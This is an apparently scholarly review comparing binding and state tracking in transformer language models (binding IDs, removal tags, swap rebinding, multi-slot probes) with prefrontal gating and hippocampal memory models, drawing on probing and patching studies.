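Binding vectors accommodate new addresses more easily than stripes do. Smolensky notes that a network with registers can hold any number of different fillers but has a fixed set of roles, whereas any pattern of activity can serve as a distributed role. Feng and Steinhardt's mixtures of labels are consistent with this, though they tried only mixtures of two measured differences.

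The two systems also acquire their addresses differently. Kriete and colleagues built the addresses into their indirection model in advance. A transformer has to learn its labels, as well as the matching queries and keys, and it then assigns the labels afresh in every text. This may partly explain why Kriete and colleagues' network learned from 200 different sentences and Traylor and colleagues' transformers from 100,000 sequences, though the tasks are too different for the ratio to mean much.

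### Are the two functionally equivalent?

The case for equivalence is that, given a role, both systems return whatever value currently fills it. In both, replacing the value leaves the address unchanged, and exchanging two addresses exchanges the answers. Exchanging both the pointers and the contents of two filler stripes would restore the original answers, just as the double label swap did in LLaMA-30b. Smolensky gives a more general reason not to make too much of location. With a few qualifications, a network whose units only compute weighted sums can behave identically whether it uses registers or distributed roles.

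That argument doesn't fully apply here, because attention and the brain model both contain nonlinear steps. The systems also differ in which lookups are easy. A label is part of the activations at both "Bob" and "Thailand", so it can link them in either direction, as it did in Feng and Steinhardt's tests with three linked terms. Because a stripe's address is not part of its contents, the indirection network could find which role "steak" fills only by checking its filler stripes for the word and then its role stripes for a matching pointer. Kriete and colleagues did not train it to do this.

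On balance, binding vectors and stripes are equivalent as ways of looking up a value by its role, but they store the value differently. Damage should reveal the difference, as Smolensky predicts for local and distributed versions of the same network. Destroying the letter stripe would remove the brain model's memory for letters on every later trial, unless it learned to use another stripe. Erasing a transformer's activations at "Thailand" would remove one country from one passage, and the same label would still work in the next. A lasting loss in a transformer would require damage to the weights that create the labels or the heads that compare them, which would probably affect several pairs at once.

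## What happens to a binding when the facts change?

The facts in Feng and Steinhardt's passages don't change. Consider a passage in which a peach is in Box 1, followed by "Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the watch into Box 1." In the brain model, the gate of the stripe for Box 1 opens and the watch replaces the peach. In a transformer, later tokens can't change the activations at earlier ones, so the peach keeps its vector and its binding ID until the end of the text.

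The model could still get the same effect as replacement by writing an updated list of contents at a later token, such as the full stop after each change. A single vector near the end of the text should then encode what is in every box. Alternatively, the model could leave each change where the text mentions it and work out the result only when it reaches a question. The vector would then encode the contents of the box in the question and little about the others.

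### One box or all seven

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions on texts about seven boxes, with up to 12 changes that added, removed or moved objects. They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama 2 further trained on code. Their probes read the activation at the final "the" in questions such as "Box 1 contains the".

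| Probe | What it predicts for each object | Chance | Accuracy on mentioned objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | Which box it is in, if any | 0.12 | Below 0.3 |
| Queried box | Whether it is in this box | 0.5 | Nearly 0.9 |

The gap between the two probes is smaller than it looks, because the first has to choose among eight options and the second between two. The second probe's accuracy is also easy to reach when most objects are absent from the queried box. If a text mentions seven objects and one is in that box, a probe that always predicts "absent" is right 86% of the time.

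Another comparison in the study is fairer because both probes give yes-or-no answers about a single box. At the end of the question, the probe found 63% of the objects in the box, and 57% of its yes answers were correct. At the box's number in the sentence describing a change, before any question, these figures were 29% and 13%. The contents of a box are therefore much easier to read once the question has named it, which matches the second prediction.

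After processing the question, a model could still apply the changes in order across successive layers. If so, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues found that both were most readable at about the same layers, and concluded that the model combines the relevant changes in parallel. This test could miss small differences in timing because the earlier and final contents overlap.

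Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results, but both models were often wrong in the format the probes used. When one change affected a box that was not empty at the end, CodeLlama-13B listed the box's exact contents only 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B scored 28.8% with empty boxes included, and 91.3% when the prompt began with two worked examples. The probes may therefore not show how Llama-3.1-70B tracks changes when it performs well.

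### Adding an object and removing one

Putting an object in a box needs no new mechanism, because "Put the watch into Box 1" links two words just as "the watch is in Box 1" does. Tang and colleagues used path patching and found four groups of attention heads for each kind of sentence, matching the four groups in the static box task. The two circuits share many of the heads that carry the result to the final token, but few of the heads that first link an object to its box. Both circuits pass on the object's place in the order through much the same subspace. Directions learned from one kind of sentence redirected the lookup equally well for the other.

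An object added to a box becomes an additional entry, so the model has to find two entries if the box already held something. CodeLlama-13B often named only the original contents or only the new object, and it gave the full correct answer in 19% of cases.

Removal is harder to explain, since the model has to stop an existing entry from being the answer. Tang and colleagues propose that the model tags the object in the removal sentence. They first compared texts with and without such a sentence. Removing an object lowered its rank among the possible answers relative to other objects, even when the sentence removed it from a different box than the one in the question.

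The researchers then trained probes to tell whether an object was present in a box, absent from it, or removed from it. The probes worked at both the object and the box number in the removal sentence. To find out which the model uses, the researchers erased the directions the probes relied on. Erasing them at the object in an early layer made the model name the removed object again. Erasing them at the box number did not, although the probes were more accurate there. So the tag the model uses marks the object itself as removed, not its link to the box.

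In the standard texts, each object is in only one box, so suppressing it everywhere gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues predicted that models would fail in three situations where it does not:

- **Wrong box:** the hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0. The question is about Box 3.
- **Two copies:** there is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. The text removes the one from Box 0 and asks about Box 3.
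- **Object put back:** the text removes the peach from Box 1, puts it in Box 0 and asks about Box 0.

The table gives the share of 300 texts in which the model wrongly suppressed the object. "Repaired" is the share of these failures in which erasing the tag in the best single layer restored the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
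| Two copies | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Object put back | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The case with two copies is the clearest test. A person could read "Remove the hat from Box 0" as a mistake and assume the hat is gone, but removing one of two pills gives no reason to think the other is gone too. A gated memory would clear the stripe for Box 0 and leave the stripe for Box 3 unchanged.

The repairs are good evidence that the tag causes many of the failures in the first two situations. Putting an object back also requires the model to register that the "put" came after the "remove", and erasing the tag can't fix a failure to do that. Llama-3.1-70B almost always got this right, so a later sentence can override the tag in that model. Its repair rate of 0.50 comes from only a few failures. Suppression everywhere is therefore a strong tendency in these models, with exceptions.

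### Swapping two objects without moving them

A swap changes two pairs at once. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then says to swap the items in Box S and Box R, and asks what Box R contains.

They propose that the original pairs keep their binding IDs and that the model applies the swap to the ID it is looking for. A swap of pairs *i* and *j* is a function ρ with ρ(*i*) = *j*, ρ(*j*) = *i* and ρ(*k*) = *k* for every other pair. In the example, it exchanges IDs 0 and 1:

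| Box in the question | Original ID | ID after ρ | Object with that ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 1 | sock |
| S | 1 | 0 | rabbit |
| T | 2 | 2 | toy |

For Box R, the model starts with ID 0, changes it to 1 and retrieves the sock, which still has the ID it received as the contents of Box S. Oh and Demberg call this retrieval-conditioned rebinding.

Activation patching in Gemma-2-9B showed that information about the sock went straight from its original mention to the final token in the later layers, while information about the two boxes went through the swap sentence and the question. This suggests that the model did not store a new pair of Box R and the sock at the swap, because information about the sock should then have passed through the swap sentence too.

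A further test patched the full stop after the swap and then asked about each box in turn. If that token held a complete updated list, the patch should have changed the answers for all the affected boxes, but it had a clear effect for only one. Patching the colon after "Answer" had a stronger effect for every box. That result is less informative, because the colon comes after the question and would hold the result of the lookup under either explanation.

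Path patching then identified 38 of the model's 672 attention heads as the circuit for this task. With only these heads intact and the others replaced by their average output, the model ranked the right object first in 89% of cases. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects.

One group of 17 heads seems to hold the pointer. To test this, Oh and Demberg used a source text that mentions Box S before Box R, which makes the answer the first object instead of the second. They copied these heads' attention pattern at the colon into the original run. The raw score of "rabbit", the first object in the original text, rose by 6.79. In a control, the source text kept the order of the boxes but had new objects, including an egg, and the score of "egg" rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore determine where the model attends. The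 rise for "rabbit" is stronger evidence than the control, because the patch copied only attention weights and the original text contains no egg.

The researchers also shifted the binding ID in these heads' queries, in their keys, or in both. If the heads match the ID in the query to the ID in the key, either shift alone should redirect attention to the wrong pair, and the two together should cancel out. The table shows the change in the log ratio of attention on the wrong pair to attention on the right one. A value of 2.66 means the ratio itself grew about 14-fold.

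| Model | Queries shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Gemma-2-9B behaves as predicted. Gemma-3-12B shows the same pattern very weakly, with the ratio growing by only about a third. In the Llama models, shifting the queries does little and doesn't cancel the effect of shifting the keys, so Oh and Demberg conclude that the keys carry most of the binding information there.

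But a key can select a token only if it matches something in the query, so the Llama queries probably hold the pointer in a form that the averaged shift misses. The pointer may be spread over several subspaces, for example, as the researchers acknowledge. Lee and colleagues did find binding subspaces in both the queries and the keys of Llama 3.1-8B, though in texts without swaps.

The main experiments used a single swap. The researchers found the same flow of information with five boxes and a second swap as a distractor, but they did not test chains of swaps on the same box, where the model would have to combine several swaps in the right order.

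### What the swap sentence stores

These results describe what models use, which may be less than what they store. Wu and Shomali (2026) separated the two in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*. They let a model read which item was in which box, followed by "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B". They then hid every sentence that named an item and asked what one of the two boxes contained. The model could answer only from the keys and values at the swap sentence, which names no items.

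Three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters got at most 6% of these questions right. Wu and Shomali then trained a small add-on that changed how the question and answer tokens read the earlier activations, without changing those activations. Accuracy rose to between 75% and 100%. The swap sentence therefore contains information about the items, but the original models hardly use that information to answer. The add-on may do some of the computation itself, since the study did not compare add-ons of different sizes.

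However, a line that describes an operation stores what the operation needs, not an updated list, and the calculation comes later. In a version with program code, after the line *a* = *b* + 1, the add-on found the value of *b* at the token "b", mainly in layers 12 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. It added the 1 only when the question asked for *a*, and it could not recover variables that the line didn't mention.

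The original model uses this record mainly to locate the value it needs. In one program, *b* was 18 and *c* was 20, so *a* = *b* + 1 gave 19. When the researchers replaced the activations at that line with those from *a* = *c* + 1, the original model output 21 in 64% of cases. It never did so when they also hid the line *c* = 20, so it had been reading the value from that line.

The record can also preserve information that an update makes obsolete, whereas a stripe loses an object's old location when it takes in a new one. In stories where a character moves an object, a trained add-on identified the object's original location from the sentence about the move in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 4% for the original model.

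### When the old value wins

Old values stay in the context, so the model can retrieve one by mistake. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave a variable new values and asked for the current one. Qwen2.5-7B made 333 errors, and 331 were old values of the right variable. It was nearly perfect on texts of the same length in which the variable never changed.

When Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B answered with an old value in dialogues about changing preferences, the current value was usually still readable from the final layer, where a probe gave it an average probability of more than 80%. The models therefore failed mainly at selecting the current value. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that several old values can together outweigh the current one, through the same effect that lets many ignored symbols draw attention away from a stored symbol.

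They also raised the scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones in selected attention heads. This increased Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 42% to 89%, although a separate program had to identify the current value for the heads. A simpler version with a fixed adjustment hardly helped Qwen2.5-14B.

An experiment on Pythia-160M shows that a model can lose a correct update as the dialogue continues. The researchers repaired the attention key at the latest update in cases where the model had failed. This corrected 92.8% of the errors when the question followed immediately, but only 8.7% of the same errors when the rest of the dialogue came first, including another mention of the old value.

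Instructions to forget earlier values or focus on recent ones do not solve the problem either. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, found that they helped only slightly. People's recall, by contrast, levels off as old values accumulate, and the paper cites work attributing this to people actively unbinding outdated associations. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, report that earlier associations disrupted later ones more than the reverse in all 39 models they tested, the opposite of the usual human pattern. But old associations interfere with human memory to some extent, so the clean replacement in the brain model is an idealisation too.

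### Small models that keep track

Transformers can learn to compute an up-to-date state before anyone asks about it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the current arrangement of three or five objects after every step in a sequence of 100 rearrangements, and the models learned to do so.

They combined neighbouring rearrangements into larger ones, then combined those, rather than going through the steps one by one. Suppose boxes 1, 2 and 3 hold A, B and C, and a text swaps boxes 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 1 and 3. The first two swaps together turn ABC into BCA, moving the first item to the end. The last two move the last item to the front. The two results combined show that the four swaps cancel out, without working out the arrangement after the third swap.

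Each layer can double the number of steps covered, so about seven layers are enough for 100 steps. Patching and probing results from the trained models matched this pattern. Some models also used a shortcut, first working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. Most models were accurate on sequences up to about the length they were trained on, then failed abruptly on longer ones.

These results show that a transformer need not wait for the question, but they don't contradict the findings on CodeLlama and Gemma. Li and colleagues trained their models to give the full state at every token, which ordinary text rarely requires, and they leave open whether models use the same method for natural language. Tang and colleagues suggest that the results also differ because their own sentences name the objects being put somewhere, removed or moved, so a model can search for those names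 later without tracking the state.

The training signal does seem to matter. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, turned a similar task into program code with print statements that reveal the state along the way, and trained networks to predict the next token. Transformers failed, while some linear recurrent networks succeeded. Those networks carry a fixed-size state and update it at each token, which is closer to a gated memory.

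### Writing the current state down

A language model can also update its memory by writing. If it writes "Box 1 now contains the watch" while working through a problem, it can look up that pair at later tokens as it would any other. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes such reasoning text as the state of the computation, because only the tokens persist from one generation step to the next. Written steps also reduce the number of changes the model must combine within its layers. Tang and colleagues cite several studies that found this, including *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025). Tang and colleagues also found that their probes for removal tags, when applied at the box number, were less accurate for sentences later in the text. They suggest that written steps help by splitting the task into shorter contexts, but they didn't test this.

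Writing a new value doesn't delete the old ones. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, brief reasoning made Qwen2.5-7B more accurate, but every remaining error was an old value. With 256 old values in the text, GPT-4o answered with one of them in 32 of 36 cases, even with brief reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

Stronger models struggled with more complicated histories. Guo and colleagues used warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, each of which could depend on earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18, and the length limit cut off nine of its other responses. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the final state directly.

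A single error can make long written reasoning fail even if each lookup is very reliable, so these failures don't have to come from retrieving old values. If all 2,048 operations mattered to the answer, an error rate of one in 2,000 per operation would leave only about 36% of the answers right.

### Replacement and selection

The analogy with gated updating fails at the central step, replacing the stored value. In the brain model, opening the input gate changes what is stored, so nothing more is needed to keep the old value out of the answer. In the language models tested on ordinary text, a change adds another entry, and the answer depends on how the model later combines the entries. The closest thing to an update while the model reads the text is the tag on a removed object, but that tag applies to the object rather than to its place in a particular box.

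Output gating is a better match, because the heads that redirect the lookup after a swap select one stored item without changing the others. The swap also resembles the indirection model of Kriete and colleagues, in which exchanging two pointers would exchange the contents of two roles without moving any word. That network would change its pointers when it received the instruction, whereas Gemma-2-9B seems to apply the change mainly after the question.

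The two designs should therefore differ on questions about the past, such as what Box R held before the swap. Gemma-2-9B still stores the rabbit under Box R's original binding ID, so it would only have to skip the remapping. The brain model could answer only if it had saved the earlier contents in another stripe.

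## How many bindings can be held and used at once?

Human working memory holds only about four items, so if the brain stores each item in its own stripe, people seem to have few stripes available. Psychologists disagree about what causes the four-item limit. In slot theories, memory has a fixed number of places, each item takes up one and stays precise, and people lose whatever doesn't fit. In resource theories, the number of items isn't fixed, but they all share a limited resource, so each becomes less precise as more are added.

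The gating model looks like a slot theory because its stripes are separate. In *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, Soni and Frank let the model combine two items in one stripe, which stores them less precisely, and tested whether it would learn when to do so.

### Two colours in one stripe

In the colour-wheel task, a participant sees several bars, each with its own colour and tilt. After a delay, one bar reappears in grey, and the participant picks its original colour on a wheel. The tilt serves as the role and the colour as the value.

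The network received the bars one at a time and had two stripes. The input stripe could store only the exact colour of the current bar. The chunk stripe received its input through an extra layer, which also received the colours already in memory. Similar colours activate overlapping sets of neurons, so when a new colour was close to a stored one, this layer represented a colour between the two. When the colours were far apart, it represented only the new one.

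Suppose the network has stored a green at 120 degrees on the colour wheel and then receives another at 140 degrees. The extra layer might settle on 130 degrees. If the chunk stripe stores that colour, the network can report either bar's colour with an error of 10 degrees, and the input stripe stays free for a red bar. The two green bars keep their separate tilts, but both tilts lead to the same stripe and the same colour.

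The network learned from dopamine signals which gates to open, as in the earlier gating models. Soni and Frank trained at least 80 networks for each condition, with two, three or four bars to remember, and compared them with networks that had two input stripes and no chunking.

With two bars, the two kinds of network performed about equally well, though chunking made some answers slightly less precise. With three or four, the chunking networks guessed less and gave more answers close to the right colour. They also recalled a red bar better when the other bars were similar in colour, but not when the other colours were far apart. This is good evidence that merging two colours freed space for a third. The networks' learned bias toward the chunk stripe grew with the number of bars.

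On a task with four bars, Soni and Frank compared two-stripe chunking networks with eight-stripe networks that had no chunking. The eight-stripe networks had twice the space they needed, but they recalled the exact colour no more often. They opened an average of 2.53 output gates per question, compared with 1.08 in the two-stripe networks, so other colours often contaminated the answer. However, the chunking networks gave no answer in about 24% of trials, twice the rate of the eight-stripe networks.

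Soni and Frank attribute the trouble with extra stripes to credit assignment. After a good answer, dopamine strengthens all the gates that recently opened, including those that contributed nothing. They also calculate how often a network without chunking would succeed by opening gates at random. With *n* stripes and *N* bars, it recalls the first bar with probability

((*n* − 1)/*n*)ᴺ⁻¹ × 1/*n*

because each later bar has to go into a different stripe from the first, and the right output gate then has to open. For four bars, this gives 6.3% with two stripes, 10.5% with four and 8.4% with eight. Chance success is therefore rarer with eight stripes than with four, but more common than with two, so the formula alone can't explain why two stripes did so well. Their other explanation fits better. A network that keeps using the same chunk stripe gets more practice with its gates, and a merged colour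 is often close enough to earn a reward.

Some networks also learned to store less than they could. With three or four bars, the networks without chunking often left one of their two stripes empty, because wrong answers had weakened even the useful gates.

The prefrontal cortex has far more than four stripes, so Soni and Frank suggest that people's limit comes from the difficulty of learning to manage many of them. They describe this explanation as somewhat speculative. An adult can do the colour-wheel task after hearing the instructions, while the network had to learn everything from random weights. If the explanation is right, most of the relevant learning in people must happen long before the experiment.

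### Two characters at one token

A transformer does not need to economise in this way, because every new token adds a vector to its memory. The closest equivalent to a shared stripe is a single token that carries information about two entities. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, looked for such tokens in Qwen3-32B.

They wrote 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters, with four sentences per character. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. The researchers saved the activations at every full stop in layer 45 of the model's 64, then trained what they call a multi-slot probe on them:

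1. Take the activation *h* at one full stop and choose a character that the text has already described.
2. Pass *h* through four linear classifiers, called slots. Each slot *k* gives every trait a score, *z*ₖ = *W*ₖᵀ*h*. All eight characters share these four slots.
3. Pass *h* through a router that belongs to the chosen character. It gives each slot a weight αₖ, and the four weights add up to 1.
4. Add up the weighted scores, Σₖ αₖ*z*ₖ, and turn the result into a probability for each trait.
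5. Adjust the slots and routers together until the probe predicts the traits as well as it can, then test it on new prompts.

The routers allow for one representation of Alice's patience in her own sentences and another in Bob's, whereas an ordinary probe would assume the same representation in both. The slots were not assigned roles in advance. After training, one slot read each character's trait in that character's own sentences, and a second read it in the next character's sentences. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot.

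The table shows the probe's accuracy with different numbers of slots, averaged over every full stop and every character described before it.

| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots | 7 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.3% |

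These averages look low because many predictions concern characters from much earlier in the text. A probe that always got the current and previous characters right and guessed the rest would score about 46%, close to the results with two slots. In Qwen3-32B, accuracy was nearly perfect for the current character, high for the previous one and much lower for most earlier ones. The exception was the first character, which the probe could still read long after the text had moved on to others.

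The two slots are read from nearly unrelated directions, with a correlation of only 0.11 between their weights. For each slot, the researchers also measured how similar the weights were for every pair of traits, such as bravery and honesty. These similarities differed between the slots, with a correlation of 0.34, so the prior-entity slot is not just a rotated copy of the current-entity slot.

If "patient" had the same vector in both slots, a token in Bob's description could not show which character was patient. With separate directions, the token works like a set of Smolensky's role registers, one for the current character and one for the previous character.

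The slots are defined relative to the current position. When the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, the same two slots appeared, and neither belonged permanently to one speaker.

### What the prior-entity slot is used for

Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether the model uses the second slot. They gave it lists such as "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny," followed by two more characters, David and Elaine. They changed the information about Alice in Bob's tokens.

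In the first test, the model had to say who came after Alice. The source text swapped Alice and Carol, which made David the right answer there. The researchers copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from the source text into the original. Those sentences were identical in both texts, but the characters before them differed. The patch shifted the model's answer from Bob towards David, and worked better through keys than through values. The model therefore seems to find Bob by looking for a token whose previous character is Alice.

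For the second test, the prompt asked whether any neighbours in the list had opposite traits. The researchers averaged activations from 1,000 lists to find a direction for each trait of the previous character. At the word "cool", they then removed the direction for a tall predecessor and added the one for an uncool predecessor. The model became more likely to report opposite traits when they made this change in the input to the MLPs, but not when they made it in the token's keys and values. The model evidently compares the two characters at Bob's token rather than later. The question came before the list in this test, so the model could use it while processing the list.

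The other two tests asked for ordinary facts:

| Question | Effect of changing Bob's record of Alice | Effect of changing Alice's own tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Almost none | Answer shifts |
| What is the tall character's name? | None | Answer shifts |

The first row is stronger evidence than the second. In the first test, the original text described Alice as funny and didn't describe anyone as tall. The patched record at Bob's token was therefore the only sign of a tall character, and the model still didn't use it. In the second test, Alice's tokens still linked her to "tall", and they could have outweighed a conflicting record at Bob's token.

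A probe can therefore read Alice's trait at Bob's token even though the model can't retrieve it from there to answer a factual question. The attention heads used to find a tall character seem to search only the current-entity slot. However, the model does use the record of Alice at Bob's token as an address when the question is who came after her. Similarly, in earlier experiments on swap sentences, a small add-on could recover information that the original models hardly used.

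### "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food"

In most texts this limit does no harm, because the model can go back to Alice's own tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey looked for a sentence in which it can't: "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." What does Bob prepare? The answer is drinks:

| | Who prepares it | Who consumes it |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Alice | Bob |
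| Drinks | Bob | Alice |

The object of "Alice prepares" comes only after Bob's verb, so the token "food" has to be linked to both people at once. The model has to keep each person paired with the right verb, because "food" and "drinks" go with the same people and verbs. A list of these, or a plain sum of their vectors, would be the same for both objects. The model could form one vector for "Alice prepares" and another for "Bob consumes", or put each pair in its own slot. It could also avoid storing both pairs at one token by putting one at "food" and the other at the full stop.

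Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with 100 such passages and four questions about each. They gave the model the start of each answer, such as "Bob is the one who prepares", and took its next word as the answer. Guessing between the two objects gives 50%. A score of up to 75% is not much better, because a model can reach it by storing one of the two links at each object and guessing the other.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger open models often failed, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B. So did GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Within each family, the more capable models did better.

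Most models were almost perfect when four separate sentences stated the same facts. They also improved substantially when the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". That sentence also links two people to one object, but the model can store one link at "Alice" and the other at "Bob". This supports the idea that storing two links at one token causes the difficulty. However, the original sentence also has a rarer structure, which may account for some of the errors.

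Two models succeeded, so the failures don't show a fixed limit of one usable binding per token. How those two do it is unknown, because both are closed and outside researchers can't inspect their activations. The test also didn't let models write out their reasoning. A model that first rewrites the passage as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food" gives each link its own tokens, which turns the task into the easy version.

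### Performance falls although nothing is lost

A model can also perform poorly when each token has only one item to store. For example, the ordering signal blurs in the middle of long lists. Gong also found that 15 models, like people, became worse at telling matches from non-matches on the *N*-back task as *N* increased, even though every letter was still in the context. The models' median sensitivity, a measure that is zero at chance, fell from 2.57 with *N* = 1 to 0.91 with *N* = 4 and 0.52 with *N* = 6.

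The activations also contained information about where a letter had appeared. Gong compared true matches with lures, letters that had appeared at a nearby but wrong distance. With *N* = 2, the models' outputs favored "match" more strongly for the true match than for the lure in 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A linear probe of the same activations ranked almost all such pairs correctly.

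Removing half of the other letters' identity information, which had helped nearly all the models, raised Qwen2.5-14B's sensitivity at *N* = 3 from 1.60 to 3.38. Without this edit, its sensitivity was only 2.42 on the easier task with *N* = 2. The number of items a model can use in this task depends heavily on how much the items interfere with each other.

### Is the context more like episodic memory?

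Some researchers compare a transformer's context with episodic memory, which is memory for particular events and depends on the hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe. This comparison seems to fit unlimited storage with imperfect retrieval better than a comparison with a few gated stripes.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026), a position paper, argues that attention retrieves stored items through their relations to a cue, roughly as theories of the hippocampus describe. It gives two reasons against seeing a gate in attention. First, attention ranks and retrieves items in the same operation, so no separate circuit could hold an item back or release it. Second, a context accumulates tokens, whereas working memory selects a few items and protects them from interference.

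Gershman and colleagues develop the comparison in more detail, proposing that the hippocampus stores keys and the neocortex stores their values. On this view, people forget mainly because they can't find a memory among its competitors, not because they have run out of space. In one experiment they cite, people studied a series of word lists and then recalled the list before the latest one. Their performance depended on the length of the list they were recalling, not the latest one, so the new words had not simply pushed out the old. The number of bindings can also be large. In food-caching birds, groups of hippocampal neurons had distinct patterns for more than 100 hiding places.

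Gershman and colleagues also argue that people can't report the contents of a key. Someone with a name on the tip of their tongue can tell that it is in memory but can't produce it. The prior-entity slot is partly similar, because Bob's record of Alice helps the model find Bob but doesn't help it report that Alice is tall. But the MLPs also use that record to detect conflicts, which a key wouldn't do. Gershman and colleagues call the links between the brain and key-value memory speculative.

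There is causal evidence that a language model uses something like the time stamp of an episode. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama 3.1 models a whole Agatha Christie novel, then showed them two passages and asked which came first. They also tested 97 people who had recently read the book. Both models and readers did better when the passages were further apart. Shuffling the text in blocks of four sentences hardly affected the models, so they weren't relying mainly on the plot.

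In each model, Pink and colleagues found one attention head that retrieves a passage's position in the text along a single direction. Removing that direction from the head's output reduced accuracy at judging order by 10 to 15%, leaving it close to chance on average. This is good evidence for a time signal, but judging order doesn't require binding an entity to an attribute. They also point out that attention keeps almost lossless access to earlier text, while human episodic memory loses a great deal.

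Researchers who see gating in attention can answer Seol's first objection by pointing to the small transformers that Traylor and colleagues trained. Although attention combines keys and queries in a single formula, patching the keys and patching the queries had separate effects, like those of an input gate and an output gate respectively. Soni and Frank describe their own network similarly, with the tilt as the query and the colour as the stored content. Seol's second objection still stands, because the symbols that Traylor and colleagues' transformers ignored remained in the context.

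The two comparisons may also apply to different parts of the process. Zheng, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization*, combine them in one model. A recurrent network represents prefrontal working memory, and a separate key-value store represents the hippocampus. The model explores small mazes to find a hidden target, saves a memory after each trial and later returns to some of the mazes.

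When a maze had the same cue on both visits, the model could find the right memory by matching the cues directly. In a harder version, the second cue was related to the first by a fixed rule but didn't resemble it. The model then did better when its prefrontal part learned to produce the keys and queries than when it searched by the raw cue. In this model, the store can hold many memories, and the small working memory determines the keys used to label them and the queries used to find them.

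A transformer could divide its memory in a similar way. The activations at earlier tokens would be the large store, and the vector at the current token would be the small working memory that produces the query. In Qwen3-32B, this vector mainly describes two characters. Zheng and colleagues built their two memories as separate modules, but in a transformer the same vector serves as both working memory and a lasting record, because the current token's keys and values join the store as soon as the model computes them.
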